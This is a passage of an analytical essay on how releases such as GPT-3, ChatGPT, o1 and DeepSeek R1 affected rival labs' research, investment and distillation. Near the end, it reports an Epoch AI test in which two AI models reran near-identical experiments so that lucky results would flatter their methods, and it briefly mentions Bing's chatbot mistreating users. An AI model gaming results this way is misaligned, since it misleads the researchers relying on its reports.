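GPT-3 could have arrived early without changing anyone else's plans. Cottier separately estimated that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at both Google and DeepMind by 6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11-month figure and adjusted it by intuition after hearing from three researchers.

Irving said that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after he joined in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". He didn't specify whether the push came from early inside knowledge, the paper or the publicity in July. The anonymous researcher thought GPT-3 had moved other laboratories in this direction about a year sooner. Turc called GPT-3 impressive engineering but didn't think it had surprised leading researchers. She thought someone else would have reached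 the same scale eventually but couldn't guess when.

These are recollections from three people, and only Irving described what his own laboratory did. The anonymous researcher's remark also counts twice, because it is one of the three guesses behind the 11-month estimate. Cottier widened the interval partly because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had planned.

The timing of later models somewhat supports the idea that GPT-3 mattered. The first published model that met his definition, from the South Korean company Naver, came out in May 2021, a year after GPT-3. A year is long enough to build such a model from scratch, so many followers probably started only after reading about GPT-3. But publication dates can be misleading. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, only seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but didn't publish it for another year. Other laboratories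 could have had unpublished models too.

Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months to produce a better model than GPT-3, even though it had plenty of chips and had invented the Transformer, which GPT-3 used. He thinks DeepMind was faster because it had already been paying more attention to scale. If so, the demonstration may have helped most at labs where some researchers already wanted to build a large model and needed to persuade their managers.

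Leahy described a bigger change, telling Shevlane that before GPT-3 researchers widely thought scaling was "a very silly thing to do", and that this had usefully slowed progress. He called OpenAI's decision potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. Many academics may have thought scaling was silly, but several companies evidently didn't, since the largest models had grown 170-fold in the two years before GPT-3.

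Even if the 6-month figure is right, it applies to one line of work at two laboratories, not to AI as a whole. Some of the people and chips the laboratories used would otherwise have gone to different research, and nobody has estimated what that research would have produced.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion

Leahy criticised OpenAI for GPT-3 but also set out to copy the model. He wanted researchers without much money to be able to study how such models work, because he expected later ones to be dangerous.

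GPT-2 fitted on a single chip, so Leahy had been able to copy it alone. GPT-3 had to run across many chips, which took a team of engineers. Leahy said that five to ten good engineers could solve the problems, and that the main shortage was hardware. Google lent EleutherAI some chips but couldn't spare enough, and by December 2020 the volunteers were ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered to buy chips and let the group use them for free. In return, the volunteers would test the equipment and work out what customers needed to train large models.

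A worldwide chip shortage delayed the deliveries. In April 2021 Leahy told Shevlane that CoreWeave had ordered hundreds of chips but they weren't arriving. The group released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size, in February 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the largest model of its type whose weights anyone could download.

Sid Black, who led the work, estimated a 40–50% chance that the group had the skills to match GPT-3 and lacked only computing power. Cottier thought this was overconfident, because the team had never trained a model that large and would probably have run into new problems. Either way, the group, like the lower-ranked universities after AlexNet, needed more than knowledge of the method.

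### The diffusion cascade

Each follower made the next one's work easier. In what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade, developers who can't get access to a model publish tools, data and smaller models of their own, which gradually fill in what the original developer kept secret.

The chipmaker Nvidia built an 8-billion-parameter model based on GPT-2 and published the code, called Megatron-LM, in September 2019. In 2021 it added a way to spread training over thousands of chips, something OpenAI hadn't explained in its GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI, Meta and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all used this code. EleutherAI also collected and published a large set of training text called the Pile. Meta used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B, its attempt to copy GPT-3.

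Nvidia gained from this because people who used its code were likely to buy its chips. Google had a similar reason to lend its chips to students copying GPT-2. Companies that sell computing power can profit from helping followers even when they have no interest in the model being copied.

Cottier tried to put numbers on parts of the cascade, again mostly by judgement:

- Publishing all of a model's training settings saves a follower 8% of the computing cost (1% to 20%).
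- If OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner (one to six months), and Meta two weeks sooner (one to six weeks).
- Not having a suitable set of text ready to use delayed EleutherAI by four weeks (one to ten weeks).

The savings are smaller for Meta because it had more experienced engineers. The leading laboratories had their own tools, and Cottier was 90% confident that training code published long after a model would save them no more than a month. On these estimates, the cascade mainly spread existing abilities to more developers and did little to speed up the most capable developers.

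In March 2022 DeepMind, one of the followers, published a paper that probably did help the leaders. It reported that laboratories had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Cottier calculated that following its recommendations cut the computing needed to match GPT-3 to about a third, with a model of only 15 billion parameters. Every laboratory could use this result, including OpenAI. DeepMind might have found it without GPT-3, but spending heavily on large models gave it reason to study the question sooner.

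### What changed after GPT-3

Better chips also made GPT-3 cheaper to copy. Cottier estimated that the original training run cost $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) and that Meta's attempt to copy it two years later cost $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). The newer chips explain most of the difference. He later wrote that he probably shouldn't have counted Meta's model as a successful copy, so this comparison may exaggerate how much the cost of matching GPT-3 had fallen. By December 2022, he thought a group like EleutherAI could match GPT-3 using better chips and DeepMind's recommendations.

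The most advanced models became much more expensive over the same period, so new followers could afford to match GPT-3 but not its successors. Laboratories also disclosed less. Cottier found that even companies that kept their models private usually published the design and training settings, but he predicted, with 70% confidence, that the leading developers would become more secretive. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it didn't even reveal how many parameters the model had. Other laboratories could see what GPT-4 did, but they couldn't look up its settings the way EleutherAI had looked up GPT-3's.

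## The release of ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use on the web for free. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, improved versions of GPT-3. OpenAI was already selling access to similar models through its programming interface, but it had trained this one for conversation and added a simple chat window. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as a "research preview" using existing technology, according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed. At least two members of OpenAI's board found out about the release from Twitter.

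The release of ChatGPT mainly showed rival laboratories how many people wanted to use a chatbot. They learned much less about the technology than researchers had from AlexNet and AlphaGo, which surprised them with what a program could do. Rival laboratories could already buy access to models similar to ChatGPT, and Google's own PaLM was three times the size of GPT-3. OpenAI had also described ChatGPT's main training technique in a paper earlier that year.

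ChatGPT had a million users after five days and 100 million after two months. By the end of January 2023, six million people were using it every day, the most OpenAI could serve, and another 50 million had tried to sign up but couldn't. On 1 February, OpenAI started charging $20 a month for a better service. Its revenue target for 2022 had been $100 million. By early 2026, its revenue was running at about $25 billion a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

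### Google and Microsoft

Within weeks of the release, Google's managers declared a "code red" and the company rushed to release its own chatbot (Quartz, 2025). Google announced Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. In April it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that the rapid rise of language models had caught both laboratories by surprise.

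Google clearly changed its plans because of ChatGPT. It already had the models and the chips, but it hadn't offered the public a similar chatbot. It announced one, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. It is much harder to tell whether Google's research also sped up. The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind let the two laboratories pool their staff and chips, but some of the people who rushed to finish Bard would presumably have been doing research otherwise.

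Talks over Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, announced on 23 January 2023, began the previous summer, before ChatGPT's release, so the investment did not begin as a reaction to it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) appeared on 21 October, almost six weeks before the release. Documents sent to investors had given the end of 2022 as the target for closing a deal, according to Fortune (2023).

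Even the size of the investment seems to have come up before the release. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, testified about notes she had made in 2022, which said Altman had told employees that OpenAI needed to reach its $100 million revenue target to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. Elon Musk's lawyers selected the court documents for his case against OpenAI, so the record is partial. Still, the documents suggest that Microsoft would probably have made a large investment without ChatGPT, though perhaps later or on terms less favourable to OpenAI.

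### Investment

Start-up investors reacted within a few months. According to Carta's *It’s been a tough year to raise VC—unless you’re an AI startup*, AI companies using Carta's software raised $754 million in Series A rounds (usually a start-up's first large investment) in the first quarter of 2023, 58% more than in the previous quarter. Other start-ups raised 54% less, and AI's share of the total rose from 10% to 27%. Most of that rise came from the fall in other funding. If other funding had stayed the same, AI's share would have risen only to about 14%.

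The table covers a longer period. The investment figures come from Stanford HAI. Its 2022 and 2023 figures for generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures or other content) are from an earlier version of the data. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted papers at five leading AI conferences.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
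|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corporate investment in AI, including acquisitions | $361 billion | $253 billion | $201 billion | $253 billion | $582 billion |
| Private investment in AI companies | $145 billion | $113 billion | $104 billion | $151 billion | $345 billion |
| Private investment in generative AI companies | – | $3 billion | $25 billion | – | $171 billion |
| Papers on language models | under 340 | under 340 | 944 | – | 3,720 |
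| Papers on diffusion models | – | 128 | 757 | 1,696 | 2,101 |
| All papers at the five conferences | 7,875 | 8,733 | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |

Total investment in AI fell in the year after ChatGPT's release. Generative AI companies received about $22 billion more than in 2022, as Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) also shows, but other AI companies received roughly $31 billion less. Higher interest rates had hurt venture funding of every kind, so the total might have fallen further without ChatGPT. Some of the shift may also reflect companies relabeling themselves. The database identifies generative AI companies partly by keywords, as Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2025) explains, and companies had good reason to start using those keywords.

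Investment didn't pass its 2021 peak until 2025. The delay after ChatGPT's release was about as long as the one between the Netscape share sale and the surge in internet start-ups, and it makes the effect of the release similarly hard to isolate. By 2025 investors had seen much better models than the one behind ChatGPT, and several laboratories had large and growing sales.

These totals leave out what big technology companies spend on their own data centres. Struta (2025), writing for S&P Global, reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle increased their capital spending by 48% in 2024, to over $231 billion, and that most of it went to AI. Analysts expected a further 20% rise in 2025.

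Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, grew sooner. Its revenue was about $27 billion in the year to January 2023, the same as the year before. Over the next three years it rose to $61 billion, $130 billion and more than $200 billion. So AI developers were buying far more computing power in 2023, even though total investment in AI companies was falling. Revenue is an imperfect measure of computing power because Nvidia could charge more while chips were scarce, but newer chips also did more calculations per dollar.

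Much of the response came from companies that use AI but don't build it. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes a study that found about 7% more active start-ups in the sectors most exposed to generative AI. Venture capital firms that specialised in those sectors made about 8% more investments, but their first investments in a company were 12% smaller on average. If both figures cover the same deals, these firms invested about 5% less in total (1.08 × 0.88 = 0.95), spread over more companies.

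### Hiring and papers

Employers took longer to react. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examines an index of AI hiring in 27 countries. Its median was between 1.5 and 3.4 from 2018 to 2020 and negative from 2021 to 2023. It rose to 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025, partly making up for the earlier fall. Countries with more AI venture capital tended to have more AI hiring the following year, but the link disappeared without the study's adjustments for country and year.

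Researchers turned to language models in large numbers. Khanbayov and Kurban found that papers on language models made up less than 4% of the total at five conferences in 2022, 8% in 2023 and 19% in 2025. Two of the conferences, ICLR and CVPR, had closed submissions for 2023 before ChatGPT came out, so it can't have prompted the papers they published that year.

The number of papers on diffusion models, the method behind most image generators, grew about sixfold in 2023, faster than the number on language models. ChatGPT is an unlikely cause because it couldn't make pictures at the time. Image generators themselves are a better explanation, especially Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download from August 2022. Papers on reinforcement learning, an older method of training AI by trial and error, grew steadily over the same years. Language model papers might have grown quickly in 2023 even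 without ChatGPT, as diffusion papers did.

### What share prices reveal

Stock market investors can react to news on the day they hear it, which makes it easier to connect their reaction to a particular event. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) compared American companies whose employees did more of the kind of work ChatGPT could help with to those whose employees did less.

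The researchers had a language model judge which of 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations people could do more effectively with ChatGPT. They used millions of online profiles to find which occupations each company employed, then scored each company's exposure to ChatGPT and sorted the companies into five groups by score. In the two weeks after the release, shares in the most exposed group gained 0.44 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed group, or almost 5% in all.

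The gap hadn't been widening beforehand, and it didn't close afterwards. It also appeared between companies in the same industry, and it remained when the study excluded technology companies or adjusted for whether a company sold AI products. Share prices jumped on 30 November because the Federal Reserve chairman hinted at smaller interest-rate rises, but the study adjusts for how each group's shares usually move with the market, which should remove most of that effect.

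The gap grew to 9% over four months, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market*. That period includes the release of GPT-4, so the later gain can't all be credited to ChatGPT.

The two-week result is good evidence that ChatGPT changed what investors believed, but weaker evidence about AI research, because a higher share price for a bank or a law publisher doesn't fund a bigger model. The result suggests that investors expected companies to save money by using AI, which would give AI laboratories more customers. Employers seem to have expected these savings too. Job postings fell by 8% and hourly wages by 0.6% for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's exposure. These figures cover most of 2022 and 2023, so other changes in the job market had more time to affect them.

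Some of the reaction was probably just excitement. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) summarises a study that found AI-related crypto-assets did better than others after ChatGPT's launch. Buying these assets does little or nothing to fund AI research.

### If OpenAI had waited

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. It released GPT-4, a much better model, on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. According to Altman, the board had been discussing a chat product for months. If OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT in November, it would probably have given the public a better chatbot the next spring. Another company might have released a chatbot before then, since Anthropic already had one that it had decided not to release in 2022.

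Investors were also becoming interested before ChatGPT. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had spread widely in 2022, and people who had never heard of GPT-3 were sharing pictures made with them. Start-ups working on language models were already raising money at billion-dollar valuations. Corporate investment in AI had grown about 25-fold between 2013 and its peak in 2021.

The arrival of new laboratories is just as hard to attribute to one release. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, and 17 months later the company had one of the three highest-ranked models. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Musk and other founders could have been responding to ChatGPT, to GPT-4 or to both.

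### How many weeks ChatGPT saved

In early 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka tried to quantify the effect while arguing in the comments on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss the risks of AI.

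Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT made such an impression because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought that if every important event got this much credit, the total would far exceed the actual changes in investment.

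Habryka then explained where his number came from:

- Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion.
- Investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and half of that depends on how well products do. This leaves $50 billion to $125 billion that depends on products.
- ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product, so it could reasonably account for 8% to 20% of that amount, which is $10 billion.

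Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting investment so broadly. He was happy to accept $10 billion as an increase of 2 to 5% in such a large total. He also conceded part of Habryka's point about credit. Independent causes partly cancel out, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred such causes could each change it by $10 billion.

They still disagreed about how much time this saved. Christiano estimated that a lasting increase of 2 to 5% would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) one to two weeks closer, similar to the 16 days in the earlier example of 3% more inputs for three years. He estimated that an increase lasting only one year would bring it less than a week closer. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

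Part of the difference is about where the money went. Habryka thought that much of the $10 billion would go directly into building more advanced AI, and that each dollar would therefore matter three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. He had previously guessed that money spent on AI applications speeds up advanced AI only a tenth as much as money spent on research aimed at it.

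The investment data offer a rough check. Generative AI companies received about 24% of private AI investment in 2023. If that money counts in full and the other 76% counts for a tenth, the average dollar is worth 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.1 = 0.32 of a dollar aimed directly at advanced AI, which gives a multiplier of 1 / 0.32, or about three. The multiplier could be higher because many generative AI companies only sell applications, or lower because ChatGPT attracted money to those companies too.

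Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, so the multiplier explains much of the gap. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made laboratories race much harder, which would have had a far larger effect. He didn't give numbers for this, but a 5% chance of bringing advanced AI two years closer, for example, would add about five weeks on average. The total would then be 8 to 15 weeks, almost exactly his range.

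Investment data can't confirm or rule out a 5% chance of this kind. Google's code red shows that companies were racing, but not that the race would save years. Racing could also provoke a reaction that slows AI down, though Habryka worried that regulation would be harder to pass with both Google and Microsoft committed to AI. Another commenter replied that big companies often support rules that hurt smaller competitors, and that a series of startling products might make the public want regulation.

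They also disagreed about how easily another company could have made something like ChatGPT. Christiano thought training a model on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly toward users in February 2023 that he called it "economically unviable". He believed Microsoft had made it without RLHF, but he was relying on an outsider's guess. If he was right, few other companies could have quickly released a chatbot comparable to ChatGPT, though OpenAI itself could still have done so with GPT-4.

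### What later spending adds

Habryka's figures for 2023 look fairly accurate. He guessed that start-ups and new organisations would receive about $100 billion, and private investment in AI companies came to $104 billion. His guess that companies such as Google and Microsoft would spend $100 billion to $400 billion internally is harder to check, because those companies don't report AI spending separately. One commenter thought the major companies could use only about $50 billion. That would make the total about $150 billion. $10 billion would then be nearly 7% of the total, which would raise both men's estimates.

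Spending since then has been much larger than $10 billion. Corporate investment in AI rose by $329 billion in 2025 alone. No one knows how much of that rise ChatGPT caused, but if its share was just 5%, it added over $16 billion in one year. The time saved depends on the percentage increase in investment, however, and $16 billion was less than 3% of the 2025 total. That is within the range of 2 to 5% that Christiano had already accepted.

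The size of the boom alone also doesn't show how much time ChatGPT saved, if GPT-4 would have started the same boom a little later. Christiano suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. Suppose ChatGPT started the boom 15 weeks early, and the boom doubled the inputs to AI research. With the exponent of 0.5 used earlier, research would then be 1.41 times as fast. Working at the faster speed for those 15 weeks would put the field 15 × (1 − 1/1.41) = 4.4 weeks ahead. If the boom quadrupled the inputs, the lead would be 7.5 weeks.

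The lead in this calculation can't exceed 15 weeks, however large the boom. The actual lead could be longer if the public would have paid less attention to GPT-4 without ChatGPT before it, or if those 15 weeks made the laboratories compete harder for years afterwards.

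## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Rival laboratories learned more about customers than about technology from ChatGPT. OpenAI's next big surprise, o1, was more technical. This model, released in an early version on 12 September 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI hid this reasoning from users and kept its training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and explained how it had trained it. The two releases allow a rough comparison between demonstrating a capability alone and also publishing the method, though DeepSeek gave away the model itself as well.

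### What OpenAI revealed

According to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's post announcing o1, the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try something else when an approach failed. Its scores rose smoothly with more training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI charted both effects but didn't say how much computing power the charts represented.

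On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. When o1 tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it solved 83%.

Other laboratories could conclude that this kind of training was worth a lot of money, and they could see how o1 reasoned because OpenAI printed the full reasoning for a few example problems. But they didn't know whether OpenAI had rewarded every step or only the final answer, or whether o1 searched through many possible solutions before choosing one. Alibaba's Marco-o1, published that November, used a tree search like AlphaGo's. DeepSeek tried both tree search and rewards for individual steps, and later reported that neither had worked well. OpenAI's secrecy therefore made some extra work for its followers. OpenAI presumably intended this, since it gave "competitive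 advantage" as one reason for hiding the reasoning.

### The rivals that followed

| Model | Developer | First public version | Weeks after o1 | Related work before o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 10 | Published its training algorithm in February 2024 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 11 | Had been training models specially for maths |
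| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 14 | Described a maths model with extra thinking time in May 2024 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 19 | Had tried long chains of reasoning on small models |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 23 | Unknown |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 24 | Had Claude write hidden notes before answering |

Most of these companies already had some of the techniques behind o1. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes o1 as an extension of telling a model to "think step by step", a trick from a May 2022 paper. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* mentions Anthropic's hidden notes but says OpenAI took the idea much further. Rivals also had some warning, because journalists had been reporting on OpenAI's reasoning project since November 2023.

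However, a laboratory could have the ingredients for a reasoning model without planning to build one. When DeepSeek introduced its algorithm in February 2024, it raised a small model's score on a maths test only from 46.8% to 51.7%. This gain was useful but gave little hint of what a much longer run on a better model would do. Flood Sung, a researcher at Moonshot, wrote after the release of k1.5 that a co-founder had seen more than a year earlier that long chains of reasoning worked. The company had put other projects first, partly because long answers cost more to produce. If other laboratories were in the same position, o1 mainly raised the priority of an idea they already had, as GPT-3 may have done at DeepMind.

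The first model comparable to o1 came only ten weeks after it, compared with a year for GPT-3. The gap was probably shorter mainly because a developer can turn an existing language model into a reasoning model with a fairly short period of extra training. DeepSeek later reported that this training took about 147,000 chip-hours for R1, which is 12 days on 512 chips and costs $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out failed experiments, but a company could have started after seeing o1 and still published by the end of the year. The release dates therefore can't show which followers had started before seeing o1.

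Nobody has estimated when these models would have come out if OpenAI had kept o1 to itself. Given how much related work was under way, a delay of months seems more likely than one of years.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they first trained a version called R1-Zero. They started with DeepSeek's existing language model, V3-Base, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a simple program rewarded the correct ones. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others in its group:

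advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a right answer earning 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The program also gave a second reward, with equal weight, for formatting the answer properly. The team didn't show R1-Zero any examples of good reasoning.

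R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers became much longer. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team added several thousand readable examples and more rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly more than OpenAI had reported for o1.

Anyone could download R1, change it and sell products based on it. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers. It didn't release its training data or code, and its January paper left out many settings. An expanded version published in *Nature* that September gave more of them and described the problems R1 was trained on, including 26,000 in maths.

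### How fast others copied it

Four days after R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, announced TinyZero. They had used DeepSeek's approach to train a model with 3 billion parameters to play a number game, for less than $30 of computing time. The model learned to check and revise its guesses. A day later a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported that training a 7-billion-parameter model on just 8,000 maths problems had raised its score on a standard test from 52% to 77%. In February another Berkeley group spent about $4,500 on further training for the smallest of the six models DeepSeek had released, and raised its AIME score from 29% to 43%.

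These groups had known about o1 for four months, so the burst of results within days of R1 suggests that R1's published method made a difference. But a group that published five days after R1 had probably begun its experiments before R1 came out. In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, had already published a method that rewarded models for correct answers that a computer could check. R1's main contribution may have been to show that this simple approach was enough to match o1, which saved others from trying more complicated ones.

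All of these projects used models far smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Some of their gains may also have come from the models they started with. Researchers later found that the Qwen maths model used in Hong Kong improved greatly even when they rewarded its answers at random.

Larger projects found that DeepSeek's January paper left out details they needed. DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME after applying reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had plenty of engineers and chips, but when it and its academic partners tried the same algorithm on the same model, they got only 30%. They reached 50% in March 2025 after making several improvements, which they published with their code and data.

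### Investors and governments

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Shares in power companies that hoped to supply data centres also fell, while Apple's rose. This suggests that investors expected AI to need fewer chips and less electricity, which would hurt suppliers and help companies that use AI.

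The information behind the fall was already public. R1 had been out for a week, and DeepSeek had published its best-known cost figure, $5.6 million for training V3, in December. That figure covered only the final training run and left out salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. The fall came just after DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's download chart in the United States. As with GPT-3, the public reacted when it could try the product, well after specialists could have read the paper.

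Spending on data centres, one of the main inputs to AI research, rose quickly after R1's release, although investors had expected R1 to reduce it. Alphabet said in early February that it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, and it ended up investing about $91 billion. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent roughly $400 billion that year, a far larger increase than the 20% analysts had expected.

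Crediting R1 with that increase would be a mistake, because Microsoft and Meta had announced large budgets before the crash, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1 came out. The case for o1 is stronger, because OpenAI had shown that models do better when they use more computing power on each question. A company that believed this had a reason to buy more chips even if each chip did more work.

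American AI companies responded mostly with products. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", and it launched a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. But he had already said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so there is little sign that R1 changed the date. Altman also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. That August it released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2.

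In China, Alibaba announced in February that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI over three years. Tencent added R1 to its messaging app WeChat. Baidu, whose chief executive had long argued for keeping models private, said it would release the weights of its next models. Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with leading businesspeople. R1 probably changed attitudes to openness in both countries more than it changed how much companies spent.

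President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. In April his government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, but relented that summer. Officials had been considering such a restriction before R1. Still, the episode shows that a demonstration can lead a government to try to slow the follower as well as speed up its own companies.

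### Learning from a model's answers

A follower can also learn from a model by distillation, which means training on its answers, without knowing how it was trained. For a developer with a small model, access to R1 was more useful than DeepSeek's published method, reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tried both approaches on the 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model that ByteDance later used. Reinforcement learning reached 47% on AIME, while training on R1's answers reached 72.6% with much less computing power.

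Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder. Google let users read its Gemini model's reasoning, and in early 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers used 1,000 examples of it to train a reasoning model in 26 minutes on 16 chips. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, but followers could still use its answers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

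In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the "core" of the companies' strategy. The agencies say the companies used proxies and shared accounts to get around restrictions, and extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

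The advisory is weak evidence about the original R1. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of these, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, came out after R1, and GPT-5 didn't come out until August 2025. The agencies may have had later updates of R1 and V3 in mind. Their list also omits o1, the model R1 most resembled. Guo and colleagues say V3-Base was trained on ordinary web pages, some containing answers written by OpenAI's models, but that they didn't deliberately add such answers in the final phase of training.

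Chinese officials defended distillation in talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July 2026. According to Reuters, they called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific promises. Distillation is also legal and common in other countries, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models.

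A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a measurement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the advisory and separate figures from Anthropic don't show how much Chinese AI depends on distillation.

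The published experiments suggest that distillation helps followers catch up more than it advances the frontier. It can cheaply give a small model much of a larger one's skill, but a company still needs a good model to start with, and copying alone is unlikely to take that model past its teacher. Distillation could still affect the frontier indirectly, if leaders work faster because rivals are close behind, or invest less because rivals can copy the results. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models, so the borrowing goes in both directions.

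### Reinventing a method

In 2026, the research group Epoch AI ran a test that seems to bear on how long a rival would take to find a secret method by itself, although the test's purpose was to find out whether AI can do AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe giving 3,000 chip-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither AI had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

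Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran almost identical experiments so that lucky results would make their methods look better.

Models that knew the technique also fell short, so the results don't establish that publishing it gave other laboratories something they couldn't have found themselves. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably read about the technique in training, and Fable 5 was given the text of the paper, but none of them fully matched the original result. Much of the difficulty was therefore in carrying out the idea, and a laboratory's engineers might not have the same trouble. Astra did best, apparently by rebuilding part of the technique from memory, which suggests that knowing it helped. But Astra was also newer than Sol and might have done better anyway.

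The test also covered only one technique, and the models had a fixed budget. A laboratory that fails at first can keep trying, so the value of secrecy depends on how long success takes. To measure that, researchers could give the same model three starting points: no information, the news that someone had beaten the existing technique by a certain amount, and the full paper. The time saved by the news alone would be the effect of the demonstration, and any further time saved by the paper would be the effect of disclosing the method.

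## Whether AI progress sped up after the demonstrations

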